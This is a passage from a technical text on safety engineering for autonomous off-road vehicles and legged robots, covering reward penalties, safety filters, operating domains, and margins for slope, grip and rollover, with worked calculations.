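A trained controller has too many possible inputs to check one by one. A typical terrain input for a small quadruped is a grid of 17 by 11 ground heights, or 187 numbers. Even if each height could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2¹⁸⁷ possible grids, or about 2 × 10⁵⁶. With a programmed controller, an engineer can group these inputs by reading the conditions in the code, such as a rule that any step higher than 20 cm triggers a stop. A trained network has no such conditions to read, and two grids that look alike to an engineer may produce different commands.

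Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore run experiments instead of analysing the control logic. They divide the drone's mission into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and disturb the trained policy in each. In the obstacle phase, the simulated drone had to fly past a tree. It succeeded in every flight with no wind or with a 2.25 m/s breeze. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s.

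The hazard was clear before the first flight, but only the flights showed that the wind speed limit lay somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s. That limit applies only to a single tree. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%, so limiting wind speed alone would not keep this drone safe.

The team concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s around obstacles of constant size. This seems generous, because one flight in twenty failed at that wind speed and the baseline test without wind consisted of only 20 flights. Even with no failures in 20 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The baseline flights all counted as successes because the drone didn't crash, but during them it came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 m, which the team itself had defined as a hazard.

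Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every route to a loss and that it depends on the simulator's accuracy. They planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds and with a penalty for flying too close. Engineers would have to measure the limit again for the retrained policy.

### A penalty puts a price on the hazard

Even if the reward penalizes a known hazard, a trained controller can still behave in that hazardous way when doing so gains more reward than the penalty subtracts.

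Suppose the survey vehicle earns 100 points for each kilometre of progress and loses 200 points if it rolls over. In ten minutes, it covers 1.2 km at 2 m/s and 1.8 km at 3 m/s, so driving faster earns 60 extra points. Ignoring the progress lost after a rollover, the faster policy has the higher expected score as long as it raises the chance of rolling over by less than 60/200, or 30 percentage points. The scoring formula implies this threshold without stating it, and nobody on the team would have agreed to it.

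Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a way to bring such prices into the open. They compare three trips: the vehicle stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it crashes halfway. They then find the probability *p* of arriving at which the reward formula is indifferent between setting out and staying parked:

> G(parked) = *p* · G(arrives) + (1 − *p*) · G(crashes)

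G is the total reward for a trip. For a 1 km trip by the survey vehicle, G is 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and 50 − 200 = −150 for a crash at the halfway point. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving, *p*, is 0.6. At that probability, the average distance per crash is (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) times the length of the trip, or 2 km. Any policy that crashes less often than once every 2 km therefore scores better than staying parked.

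Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine published reward formulas for autonomous driving. Seven gave a higher score to the trip that ended in a crash than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a policy to crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. All nine were research formulas for roads, and one came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular off-road vehicle. But the same calculation applies to any reward that adds up progress and subtracts penalties, including the one for Wu and colleagues' 2-ton vehicle.

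The survey vehicle's penalty would have to be raised to a million points to make one rollover per 10,000 km the point of indifference. Early in training, when the vehicle rolls over constantly, a penalty that large can teach the policy to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and increasing it to its true value as the driving improves. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) automates a similar idea for walking robots by strengthening the penalties and reducing the weight of the main objective when the robot drifts towards unsafe states.

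Developers usually adjust the reward weights until the behaviour looks right. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done this. The weights may then suit the situations the developers watched, without anyone knowing how well they work in others.

The choice of what to penalize matters as much as the size of the penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a penalty for collisions alone gives a near miss the same score as a drive that kept well clear. Under such a penalty, a vehicle on a hillside that lifted two wheels off the ground and dropped back would not be penalized. The review also found that road-vehicle safety standards do not define safety in a way that a developer could put into a reward.

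With a constraint, the developer sets a limit instead of choosing a penalty weight, and the optimiser looks for the best policy within that limit. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) compares the two approaches on a legged robot. With rewards only, the engineer had to raise the weight on body contact, then raise and later lower the weight on foot slippage, and then adjust the gait. Adding three constraints one at a time solved the same problems. Yet according to *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), learned walking controllers rarely use constraints. Constrained training also typically limits how often or how likely violations are rather than ruling them out, and it covers only the hazards the developer thought to specify.

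### What a written failure condition covers

The outcome of a recent experiment depended heavily on the wording of such a condition. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2, a small quadruped, cross a 25 cm gap. A basic walking policy heads for the far side, and a safety filter changes its commands when they would lead to failure. To cross, the robot has to build up speed, crouch, jump and land. The walking policy only walks, so the filter produces most of the movement needed. Trained networks estimate the states from which the robot can still succeed, using methods described in the section on safe sets.

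The researchers defined failure with one number:

> g(x) = min{clearance margin, tilt margin, contact margin}

Here x is the robot's state. The clearance margin shrinks as the trunk gets closer to the ground, the tilt margin shrinks as the body leans, and the contact margin shrinks as any part other than a foot presses harder against something. The researchers scaled the margins to make them comparable, and the robot has failed when g falls below zero. If the margins are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, g is 0.1, and the extra clearance does not offset the tilt, which is an advantage over a reward that adds up penalties.

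Oh and colleagues trained three filters with this failure condition but different goals, and ran each for 1,000 simulated episodes. A trained adversary pushed the robot's torso with forces of up to 30 N.

| Goal of the filter | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side without failing on the way | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
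| Reach the far side and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

One filter was trained only to avoid failure, which did not require the robot to jump. The walking policy kept driving the robot towards the gap, and it almost never got across. In one illustrated failure, its front legs reached the far side while its hind legs stayed behind. The robot failed in 14.4% of episodes with this filter and 13.1% with the filter that had the fullest goal, so training only for safety did not make the robot measurably safer.

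The filter trained to reach the far side had the opposite problem. Its goal was met on arrival, so a jump that left the robot off balance counted the same as one that ended in a stable stance. Of its 874 crossings, 241 ended in failure, compared with 28 of 897 with the most complete goal.

Declining the jump did not count as success under any of the goals, although it may be the best decision for a survey robot with no urgent reason to cross. With the fullest goal, the rates for avoiding failure and for complete success are identical, so no episode ended with the robot standing safely on the near side.

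The failure rates of 13% and more come from tests against an adversary that chose its pushes to cause failures, so they do not estimate how often the robot would fail in ordinary use. With the filter that had the most complete goal, the real Go2 crossed, landed safely and then held a stable stance. The paper gives no success rate for the hardware and shows the other two filters only in simulation. Oh and colleagues caution that their mathematical guarantees assume exact calculations and do not automatically extend to the trained approximations.

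The failure condition leaves out several kinds of harm. If the robot jumped and landed feet first on a child lying in the grass, its trunk could be high, its body level and only its feet in contact with anything, so g would classify the landing as safe. g would also register no failure if the robot slid upright onto a road, knocked stones onto a path below, dropped its load or damaged its motors in a hard landing. These omissions are reasonable for an experiment about crossing a bare gap, but they become a problem if somebody takes the 86.9% as a measure of the robot's safety on a public hillside.

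Adding terms alone would not cover the missing harms. The filter receives joint positions and speeds, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, the walking command and the grid of ground heights. A child in the grass would appear in that grid as a raised patch at most. To include a margin for people, the team would need a sensor and software to detect them, as well as training with simulated people.

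### The same ground can be harmless or dangerous

The 25 cm gap is a hazard for the Go2, whose feet fit inside it. It would hardly affect the survey vehicle crossing it head-on, because a wheel 60 cm in diameter sinks by less than 3 cm before it meets the far edge. If the vehicle drives along the gap, a tyre narrower than 25 cm can drop in and tilt the vehicle sideways. A map that marks the gap as "dangerous" or "safe" is therefore wrong for one of the machines, and possibly for the same machine on a different heading.

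The failure conditions a robot needs also depend on its body. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* describes a real six-legged robot that learned to walk within 20 minutes with a reward for speed alone. It never fell, because it had enough legs to stay supported. A four-legged robot that learned in a similar time also needed a reward for keeping its body level and a separate policy for getting up after a fall. If a fall would destroy the robot, developers have to set limits on quantities such as body orientation before learning starts and enforce them throughout. A hazard list for the six-legged robot might reasonably omit falling, and a team that reused it for a heavy quadruped would miss that robot's most obvious hazard.

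The hazards of a learned controller also depend on its training. The three filters in the gap experiment avoided failure in 63% to 87% of episodes, even though they ran on the same robot with the same walking policy and the same gap. A team cannot reuse one policy's limit for another just because the robot's dimensions are the same. Nor can it assume that a limit still holds for a policy that keeps learning after release.

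### Hazards nobody thought of

No hazard list for open country is complete, which is one reason Hawkins and colleagues want autonomous machines to be resilient, meaning able to adapt safely to events nobody planned for. They distinguish fault tolerance from robustness. Fault tolerance deals with failures that engineers have anticipated and can write checks for, such as a sensor reading that contradicts the expected motion. Robustness is meant to keep the machine working properly in adverse conditions nobody specified, such as unusual light that makes a camera detect objects that aren't there.

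Resilience works best when an unforeseen cause leads to a foreseen state. If a front wheel of the survey vehicle breaks through the roof of a badger sett that no one had listed, a monitor that stops the vehicle when a wheel drops or the body tilts will respond just as it would to a ditch. Training against the adversary's pushes in the gap experiment helps in a similar way. A filter that has learned to withstand 30 N in any direction has some protection against a gust, a branch or a dog, though none of these appeared in training. This training does not protect it against a much stronger push or an edge that collapses under the robot's feet.

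Duplicating components is a common way to make a system more robust, but identical components share the same limitations, as with the spare lidar in the bramble example. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want redundant parts to differ, for instance by coming from separate teams or different specifications. This is difficult for learned controllers, because two policies from different developers would probably both learn to rely on slanted stair risers if they trained on the same faulty stairs. A programmed fallback controller, or a sensor that works on another physical principle, is more likely to fail in different situations.

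A monitor also needs bounds, and Hawkins and colleagues consider setting them one of the biggest challenges of the approach. If the bounds cover only tilt, the monitor will not react when a vehicle stands level on a ground nest or blocks the only path for a rescue team. An alarm for unfamiliar sensor readings covers more cases, but it will often go off on harmless ground and can miss dangerous ground that looks familiar. Even a timely alarm is of little use if the vehicle responds wrongly, for example by braking hard on a wet slope.

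Driving slower is one of the few precautions that help even when no one knows what the hazard is. With the braking figures used earlier, the survey vehicle needs about ten times as much distance to stop from 2 m/s as from 0.5 m/s. A vehicle that breaks into a sett at 0.5 m/s may stop with one wheel in the hole, but at 2 m/s it may well roll over before the brakes have much effect. Driving slower also makes the survey take longer, and the team cannot calculate what speed is slow enough for hazards it has not imagined.

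## Defining the terrain and conditions a machine may work in

A team that cannot list every hazard can still limit where and when the machine works. The operating domain sets these limits by listing assumptions about the surroundings, such as how steep and wet the ground gets, what grows on it and who may be there. Hawkins and colleagues put this list in the first stage of SACE because the later analysis covers only situations that fit the assumptions. If the survey vehicle's list omits frost, the team has no reason to train or test for frozen ground, and its evidence of safety does not apply when the ground freezes.

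The operating domain of a learned controller should also lie within the range of conditions in which the controller was trained. Conditions outside that range, such as slick clay for the quadrupeds in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, would need separate evidence.

### Why road vocabulary does not carry over

For road vehicles, engineers call the equivalent list the operational design domain, or ODD. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes it from the *operational domain*, which covers all the surroundings vehicles drive in. The ODD is then the part that one system can handle.

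BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses *target operational domain* for the real conditions a system may meet where it works, and notes that some of them may lie outside the ODD. For example, a vehicle designed for dry ground would face conditions outside its ODD on a rainy hillside.

In *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) merged the published road vocabularies into one table. The table covers features such as road types, road edges, lanes, signs, traffic control devices, speed limits and school zones. They found no detailed treatment of rugged terrain, dense forest or mountains.

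*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) distinguishes highways, urban roads, country roads and special areas such as parking garages. Adding terrain terms such as "hillside" to these classes would not be enough. Developers can assume that a highway is paved, has gentle bends and usually has no pedestrians, because road builders and traffic laws make it so. They can't infer grip, firmness or the presence of people from the word "hillside", so they have to state each of these separately.

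Even in a city, a road's class may not indicate how steep or slippery it is. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) gives the example of Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh, a partly cobbled street so steep that cars slide down it in winter. A map boundary around the city would include the street but would not specify its slope or friction.

### Published descriptions of off-road domains

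*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing ways to describe open ground. AMSP-06, a NATO standard for predicting where military vehicles can drive, describes terrain by soil type, roughness, moisture, slope, elevation, vegetation, snow and debris. Models built to this standard can estimate the probability that a vehicle will get across. Each value in terrain data can also be labelled as measured, inferred or assumed. Without such labels, a slope from a laser survey and a soil strength guessed from a geological map look equally reliable in a table.

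The International Society for Terrain-Vehicle Systems provides definitions and test procedures for soil moisture, density and cohesion, and for wheel slip and sinkage. In mining, a requirement called PR-5A describes the conditions in which collision-avoidance systems must work, including dust, lighting and terrain. It also includes storyboards of events such as a pedestrian walking into the work area.

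None of these fully suited farming, according to Felske and colleagues. A towed sprayer can be more than 48 m wide, and farm work changes the ground while the machine is on it. In their harvesting example, a combine turns wheat 40 to 60 cm tall into stubble of 5 to 25 cm. The definition of the domain therefore has to permit both standing wheat and stubble, and include what turns one into the other.

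Under the framework, anything not listed is outside the domain, but a listed item includes every variety of it unless someone restricts it. "Fields in Europe" therefore includes steep and snow-covered fields.

The framework's worked example is an imaginary tractor that cultivates fields with stubble up to 15 cm high. The team writes short scenarios and checks each against the list. A field in the Alpine foothills leads to a slope limit of 10%, a snowy field to the exclusion of snow and frozen soil, and a foggy one to a minimum visibility of 50 m. The team narrows the region from Europe to Germany because it could not collect data on all European conditions. The domain counts as verified once nobody can find another scenario that would change it, so verification, like a hazard list, depends on what the team can imagine.

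One of the restrictions would be dangerous in practice. A scenario with a very tall person at the edge of the field leads the team to exclude people of 2 m or more, because the imagined software might classify them as trees. But tall people will still walk into fields, and an exclusion reduces risk only if a fence, a schedule, a sensor or a person enforces it. The harvesting example handles this better. The team first allows people only inside machines, then adds others to the domain because scenarios with a dog walker and a group of spectators show that normal operation cannot keep them out.

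### How much detail to include

An operating domain should specify the height of grass as well as its presence, because height affects which hazards a robot can detect. A camera can see a 20 cm rock on a lawn but not in grass 50 cm tall. *TerrainNet* (2023), which describes a system for mapping terrain at speed, notes that large bushes are harder to cross than small ones, and that a vehicle with a high chassis can cross bushes that would stop a lower one.

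Hawkins and colleagues use indoor and urban examples to show why a domain description needs enough detail. If an office robot's domain lists only "walls", it omits their material, which matters because lidar may not detect translucent walls. A shuttle bus's domain needs separate entries for children and adults because the difference affects safety. But they warn that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

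A reasonable rule is to split an entry where the outcome in the hazard table changes. Suppose a 15 cm rock can catch the underside of the survey vehicle. Grass shorter than 10 cm leaves the top of the rock visible, while taller grass may hide it, so the team needs to divide grass height at about 10 cm but not at 3 cm. A quadruped that steps over such rocks needs different divisions for the same meadow.

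*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives the entries from hazards in a similar way for an automated parking system. It starts with the failure to detect a pedestrian and traces the events around it. For example, fog and sun angle affect detection, and a wet surface affects braking. It then divides each condition into numerical bands, such as five for visibility in fog.

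They also use simulation results to refine the limits automatically. An engineer needs to review the published rules, because in some conditions one rule permits 60 km/h and another forbids it.

Al-Shareefy and colleagues offer a coarser alternative that grades surroundings from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). These grades are easy to communicate, but a steep dry slope and a level bog could receive the same grade even though they call for different precautions.

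### A domain for the survey vehicle

The table gives a possible operating domain for the survey vehicle. The numbers are illustrative, and the slope limit would come from the tipping calculation in the next section.

| Condition | Permitted | Bands to test | How to check it during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side slope | Up to the calculated limit | Gentle, moderate, near the limit | Tilt sensor and height map |
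| Soil | Gravel, stony soil or loam | One for each | Earlier soil survey |
| Moisture | Dry or damp, no standing water | Dry, damp | Rain gauge, as an indirect sign |
| Vegetation | Up to 0.6 m, no bramble thickets | Under 0.1 m, 0.1–0.3 m, 0.3–0.6 m | Camera and lidar |
| Roughness | Steps and ruts up to 0.15 m | Under 0.05 m, 0.05–0.15 m | Lidar, but only in short vegetation |
| Visibility | At least 50 m | 50–200 m, over 200 m | Camera |
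| Light | Daylight or dusk | One for each | Light sensor |
| People | Anyone may be present | Nobody, adults, children | Camera and lidar |

The bands form 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. Testing each one in 20 ten-minute drives would take 4,320 hours, or 540 eight-hour days. Even if the machine never failed in these tests, its true failure rate in any one combination could still be substantial, as with the drone's 20 baseline flights. Splitting every band in two would produce 331,776 combinations.

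The parking system has the same problem, as its bands for headlights, ambient light, rain, fog, snow and speed produce 1,350 combinations. Off-road ground adds slope, soil and vegetation to these conditions. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, argues that even simple off-road surroundings need so many rules that the approach does not scale.

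Testers can reduce the number of combinations to test by grouping conditions according to what they affect. Slope, soil, moisture and roughness mainly affect grip and stability, and they form 36 combinations. Vegetation, visibility, light and people mainly affect what the sensors detect, and they also form 36. Testing the two groups separately means covering 72 combinations instead of 1,296.

This shortcut is easier to justify for a programmed planner with a separate perception system than for a policy that turns camera images directly into speed and turning commands. For example, wet soil looks darker than dry soil, which could change how such a policy steers even where the machine has enough grip. Developers of a learned controller would have to test some combinations across the two groups before relying on the split.

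The table also permits conditions it doesn't mention. Under the rule of Felske and colleagues, "loam" includes frozen loam and loam with badger tunnels under it, because nobody has restricted the term.

### Tighter limits after a fault or in rain

A machine may be safe throughout its operating domain only while everything works. Hawkins and colleagues therefore propose a *reduced operating domain*, which adds constraints under stated conditions. In their example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed to a place where passengers can get out. Developers can instead keep the domain and reduce what the machine does by itself, or do both. A car entering emergency roadworks might slow down, hand the driver everything except lane keeping, or do both.

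Their examples concern faults and roadworks, but rain is also an obvious trigger on a hillside. After a lidar fault, the survey vehicle might keep to vegetation under 0.1 m and drive at no more than 0.5 m/s. In rain, it might keep to gravel on gentle slopes.

Lower speeds are not automatically safe for a learned controller. A policy trained mostly at 1 to 3 m/s may stall against a root or steer erratically when limited to 0.5 m/s, because it has had little training at that speed. The team therefore has to train and test it at the reduced speed too.

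When rain begins, the vehicle may already be on a loam slope that the reduced domain excludes. It then has to drive across excluded terrain to get back inside the domain.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the main road standard for specifying an ODD, does not cover how to monitor the ODD's conditions. SACE covers this in its seventh stage, on operation outside the ODD. A machine can end up there because conditions change suddenly, its sensors miss the boundary, or the boundary is vague. In SACE's example, a farm robot may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot has no clear point at which to stop.

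Where sensors cannot measure a condition directly, engineers use an indirect measurement, or proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that detects excessive rain with the sensor for its automatic windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the permitted maximum, so this proxy is conservative.

The same sensor would be a poor proxy for wet ground, because a slope can stay slippery for hours after the rain stops and the sensor reads dry. Total rainfall over the past two days would be a better proxy, although it would not account for water from a spring or a leaking ditch.

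Because sensor readings are noisy and delayed, the limit a machine uses should also be simpler or tighter than the true one. In another example, a drone can fly in steady winds below 15 km/h and gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it uses a single limit of 12 km/h. A machine near a limit may also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". The remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The survey vehicle might stop work when visibility falls below 60 m and resume only after visibility has stayed above 80 m for five minutes.

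Soil strength is even harder to check, because the vehicle can measure it only once a wheel is on the soil. One solution is to replace the limit on soil strength with conditions that people can check. For example, the domain might permit only ground that an operator has walked and probed within the past week, with less than 10 mm of rain since. These conditions are less exact than a limit on soil strength, but the team can tell whether the ground meets them.

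Fraunhofer IESE recommends watching for surprises, which are differences between what the machine's software predicts and what its sensors then measure. If the survey vehicle's software predicts 5% wheel slip and the wheels slip by 25%, some assumption about the ground is probably wrong. A large and lasting surprise should trigger a manoeuvre to reduce risk. This method works when soil softens gradually, but it gives no warning of a crust that supports the vehicle until it suddenly breaks.

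### Estimating confidence from current conditions

Instead of a yes-or-no boundary, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate how much confidence the present conditions justify. They use a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a program updates when new observations arrive:

> P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

Here q is a claim, such as that the pedestrian detector is reliable, and e is the evidence from sensors, such as rain at dusk. The network combines the current conditions with how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how adequate the tests were, and how uncertain the detector is.

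Monte Carlo dropout estimates the detector's uncertainty by running the neural network repeatedly on the same image, each time with some randomly chosen units switched off. Widely varying answers indicate uncertainty. But a network can give consistent but wrong answers in conditions it never trained on, so it is worth including the weather and light as separate evidence.

A Bayesian network can also account for a condition that no sensor measures by averaging over its possible values. Suppose the survey vehicle crosses a patch safely with a probability of 0.99 if the soil is firm and 0.6 if it is soft. If a soil survey suggests a 90% chance of firm soil, the overall probability of a safe crossing is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951. If heavy rain lowers the chance of firm soil to 60%, the overall probability falls to 0.834. A rule requiring at least 0.95 would allow the crossing before the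 rain but not after it.

The method is a proof of concept for parking, and its results are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and they would have far less data to correct them on a hillside than in a car park. If the true chance of soft soil after rain is 70% rather than 40%, the calculated 0.834 should have been about 0.72.

### What to do outside the domain

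Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four states, according to whether a machine is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Developers examine each possible change between states. Handing over control at the boundary can be safe if someone is ready to take it. A machine should never start operating autonomously outside its domain, so a survey vehicle that restarts its computer on a flooded track must not simply resume its route.

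Handing control to a person takes time. The guidance cites a finding that drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. At 2 m/s, the survey vehicle would travel 70 m in that time. A remote operator who has watched an uneventful screen for hours may need longer to understand the situation, and will have had little recent driving practice.

The machine therefore needs a *minimum-risk strategy*, a plan for keeping risk as low as possible once it is outside the domain. Sometimes it can go back, as an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise. But a car cannot make a storm stop, so its developers have to choose another action. The usual choice is to stop the machine, which may be a bad one. Fraunhofer IESE notes that machines climbing hills cannot easily be stopped.

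A walking quadruped would fall without power, so it has to place all four feet and lower its trunk to the ground before switching off. This requires working motors and reliable control for a few seconds. If the robot is outside its domain because its learned controller performs badly on that ground, the same controller may also fail to lower it safely. A separate programmed routine would be better, provided engineers have tested it from awkward postures. On a steep, wet slope, the robot may slide on its smooth belly even after lying down successfully. Walking a few metres to gentler ground could then be safer, although it keeps the robot outside its domain for longer.

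The survey vehicle has a different problem on wet clay. Even if it brakes gently enough to avoid a slide, it needs about as much grip to stay in place as it does to descend at a steady speed. Rain keeps softening the clay, so a vehicle that stops safely at noon may slide an hour later. If there are walkers on a path below, the vehicle should creep to firm, level ground while it still has grip. If the clay is already too slippery for steering, staying still and warning people away may be all it can do.

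Both cases suggest that the machine should also be allowed to enter only places from which it can reach a safe stopping place in time. Suppose a slope keeps enough grip for five minutes after rain begins, and the vehicle needs one minute to detect the rain. At 0.5 m/s, it can cover 120 m in the remaining four minutes. With half of that distance as a margin, no point on its route should be more than 60 m from firm, level ground. The team can check this on a map before the vehicle sets out, but it would have to test that soil to find out how long the grip lasts.

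## Engineering margins for slope, grip and soft ground

The survey vehicle's operating domain permits side slopes "up to the calculated limit". To calculate that limit, engineers start from the angle at which the vehicle would tip over and subtract an allowance for each factor that could bring it closer to tipping than the measured slope alone would. They can set limits for grip and soft ground in a similar way, but errors in the margin matter more there.

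### From the tipping angle to a permitted slope

A parked vehicle on a side slope tips once its centre of mass is directly above its downhill wheels. For a track width *t* and a centre of mass at height *h*, this happens at the angle θ given by:

> tan θ = (t/2) / h

For the survey vehicle, *t* is 1.2 m and *h* is 0.7 m, so tan θ is 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and θ is 40.6 degrees.

Turning reduces this angle. At 3 m/s on a circle of 3 m radius, the vehicle accelerates sideways at v²/r = 3 m/s², or 0.31 g. If it turns uphill, weight shifts to the downhill wheels as though the slope were steeper by arctan 0.31, or 17 degrees. A payload that raises the centre of mass to 0.8 m lowers the tipping angle by another 3.7 degrees. The tilt sensor and the height map may also understate the slope by 5 degrees.

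| Step | Deduction | Angle left |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, no payload | – | 40.6° |
| Turn at 3 m/s with a 3 m radius | 17.0° | 23.6° |
| Payload | 3.7° | 19.9° |
| Error in the measured slope | 5.0° | 14.9° |

The permitted side slope is therefore about 15 degrees. Subtracting the full 17 degrees for the turn is exact if the sideways acceleration is horizontal, but slightly cautious if the vehicle turns in the plane of the slope, where the unloaded limit is about 27 degrees instead of 23.6.

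Other omissions make the result too generous. The operating domain allows ruts up to 0.15 m deep. If both downhill wheels drop into a rut missing from the height map, the body tilts by another 7 degrees, which reduces the permitted slope to about 8 degrees.

The formula also treats the vehicle as a rigid block. Baxter and colleagues say their off-road vehicle can withstand at most 5.0 m/s² (0.51 g) of sideways acceleration without rolling over, which corresponds to a tipping angle of 27 degrees. With the vehicle's track width of 1.28 m and centre of mass height of 0.67 m, the formula gives 0.95 g, or 44 degrees. Springs and tyres that let the body lean outwards probably explain part of the gap.

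If the survey vehicle fell short by the same proportion, its loaded tipping angle would be about 22 degrees, and the turn and the slope error would use up all of it. Engineers should therefore tilt the loaded vehicle on a platform until its uphill wheels lift, and subtract the safety margins from that measured angle.

### Stopping on a downhill slope

When a vehicle brakes downhill, friction slows it while gravity pulls it forwards. If μ is the coefficient of friction, the best possible deceleration is g(μ cos θ − sin θ), and the stopping distance from speed *v* is:

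> d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

The table gives the result for the survey vehicle at 3 m/s on a 15-degree slope, excluding the 0.6 m it travels before the brakes respond.

| Friction | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 m |
| 0.4 | 3.6 m |
| 0.3 | 15 m |
| 0.28 | 39 m |
| Below 0.27 | Cannot stop |

The vehicle cannot stop once μ is below tan 15°, or 0.27, because gravity then pulls harder than the tyres can grip.

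A fixed percentage margin fails near this threshold. Suppose engineers assume a friction of 0.3 and add 50% to the stopping distance, which gives about 22 m. If the true friction is 0.28, only 7% lower, the vehicle needs 39 m to stop. The same 7% drop from a friction of 0.5 lengthens the stopping distance from 2.0 to 2.4 m, so a 50% margin is ample there.

A better rule is to require a minimum deceleration on the most slippery ground the vehicle may meet. With a minimum of 1 m/s², the survey vehicle can stop from 3 m/s within 4.5 m once the brakes act. This minimum permits downhill slopes of up to 21 degrees when the friction coefficient is 0.5, up to 11 degrees at 0.3, and less than 6 degrees on slick clay at 0.2. In wet conditions, grip can therefore restrict the vehicle more than the risk of tipping does.

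The vehicle can tip over even on low-grip ground. Where the friction coefficient is below 0.857, the unloaded survey vehicle slides sideways before it tips, but if its downhill wheels then hit a rock, the body keeps moving and can roll over them. The centre of mass must rise 22 cm before the vehicle tips on level ground, but only 9 cm on a 15-degree side slope. A vehicle sliding at 1.3 m/s has enough energy for the 9 cm rise if none is lost in the impact.

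### Preventing rollovers at speed

Baxter and colleagues show how a conventional rollover constraint can miss such cases. Many planners limit sideways acceleration or require every tyre to stay loaded, which are nearly equivalent when the model treats the ground under the vehicle as a flat plane. But tyres cannot push a vehicle sideways with more than μ times its weight, where μ is the friction coefficient. At the test site, μ was about 0.4 and the vehicle's limit was 0.51 g, so no steering command at constant speed could violate the constraint. It therefore had no effect, even though ruts and banks could still roll the vehicle over.

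Their replacement is the energy constraint mentioned in the first section:

> U = MgΔh

M is the vehicle's mass, and Δh is how much further the centre of mass would have to rise to reach the point of balance. On level ground, Δh is 0.26 m for the 969 kg vehicle, and U is about 2,400 joules. U must stay above zero, so a wheel may leave the ground briefly, as often happens in ruts, without violating the constraint.

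Predicting U requires a model in which the body can roll, pitch and bounce, with a spring and damper at each wheel. At each update, the planner compares about 200,000 random steering sequences for the next four seconds. The constraint works as a penalty, much like those in a training reward, but so large that one second at the point of balance counts as much as 200,000 seconds of driving.

The penalty begins at a "10% safety factor". The baseline planner, which used the flat-ground model and a limit on sideways acceleration, had the same percentage, but the margins can be very different because the percentages apply to different quantities. Ten percent of the acceleration limit corresponds to about 2.4 degrees of tilt. If 10% of the energy limit means a tenth of the margin on level ground, the penalty begins 13 to 14 degrees before the point of balance.

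The planners had to steer along hilly trails to a goal at a fixed speed, without hitting obstacles or leaving the path. The 9,900 simulated runs used a 3D scan of an off-road park in Michigan. They covered three routes, 11 speeds from 5 to 10 m/s and three combinations of terrain detail, with 50 starts per planner for each case. Wherever the difference in rollovers exceeded the statistical uncertainty, the energy-based planner had fewer. It completed more runs than the baseline in 52% of cases and fewer in 8%, so the extra protection did not generally reduce its mobility.

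Neither planner succeeded often near the top speeds. At some lower speeds, going faster improved the results, possibly because the vibration moved from the body to the wheels. Engineers therefore cannot test a vehicle at 5 and 7 m/s and assume that its performance at 6 m/s lies in between.

The team also made 48 runs with the real vehicle at 4 to 5.5 m/s, 24 with each planner. The baseline failed once, when the vehicle slid after crossing a ridge and the safety driver had to take over to avoid trees. The energy-based planner had no failures, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. This difference could easily be chance, so most of the evidence for fewer rollovers comes from the simulations.

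Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that their planner does not account for uncertainty. It used one friction value per test setting, an existing terrain map and accurate position data. Allowances for errors in these would have to be added to the 10%.

### How far a wheel sinks

M. G. Bekker, a founder of the study of how vehicles interact with soil, described the pressure that soil can support at a given depth:

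> p = (k_c/b + k_φ) zⁿ

Here p is the pressure, z is the depth and b is the smaller dimension of the contact area. The constants k_c and k_φ describe how stiff the soil is, with k_c associated with cohesion and k_φ with internal friction. The exponent n describes how quickly resistance grows with depth. Engineers obtain k_c, k_φ and n by pressing plates into the ground.

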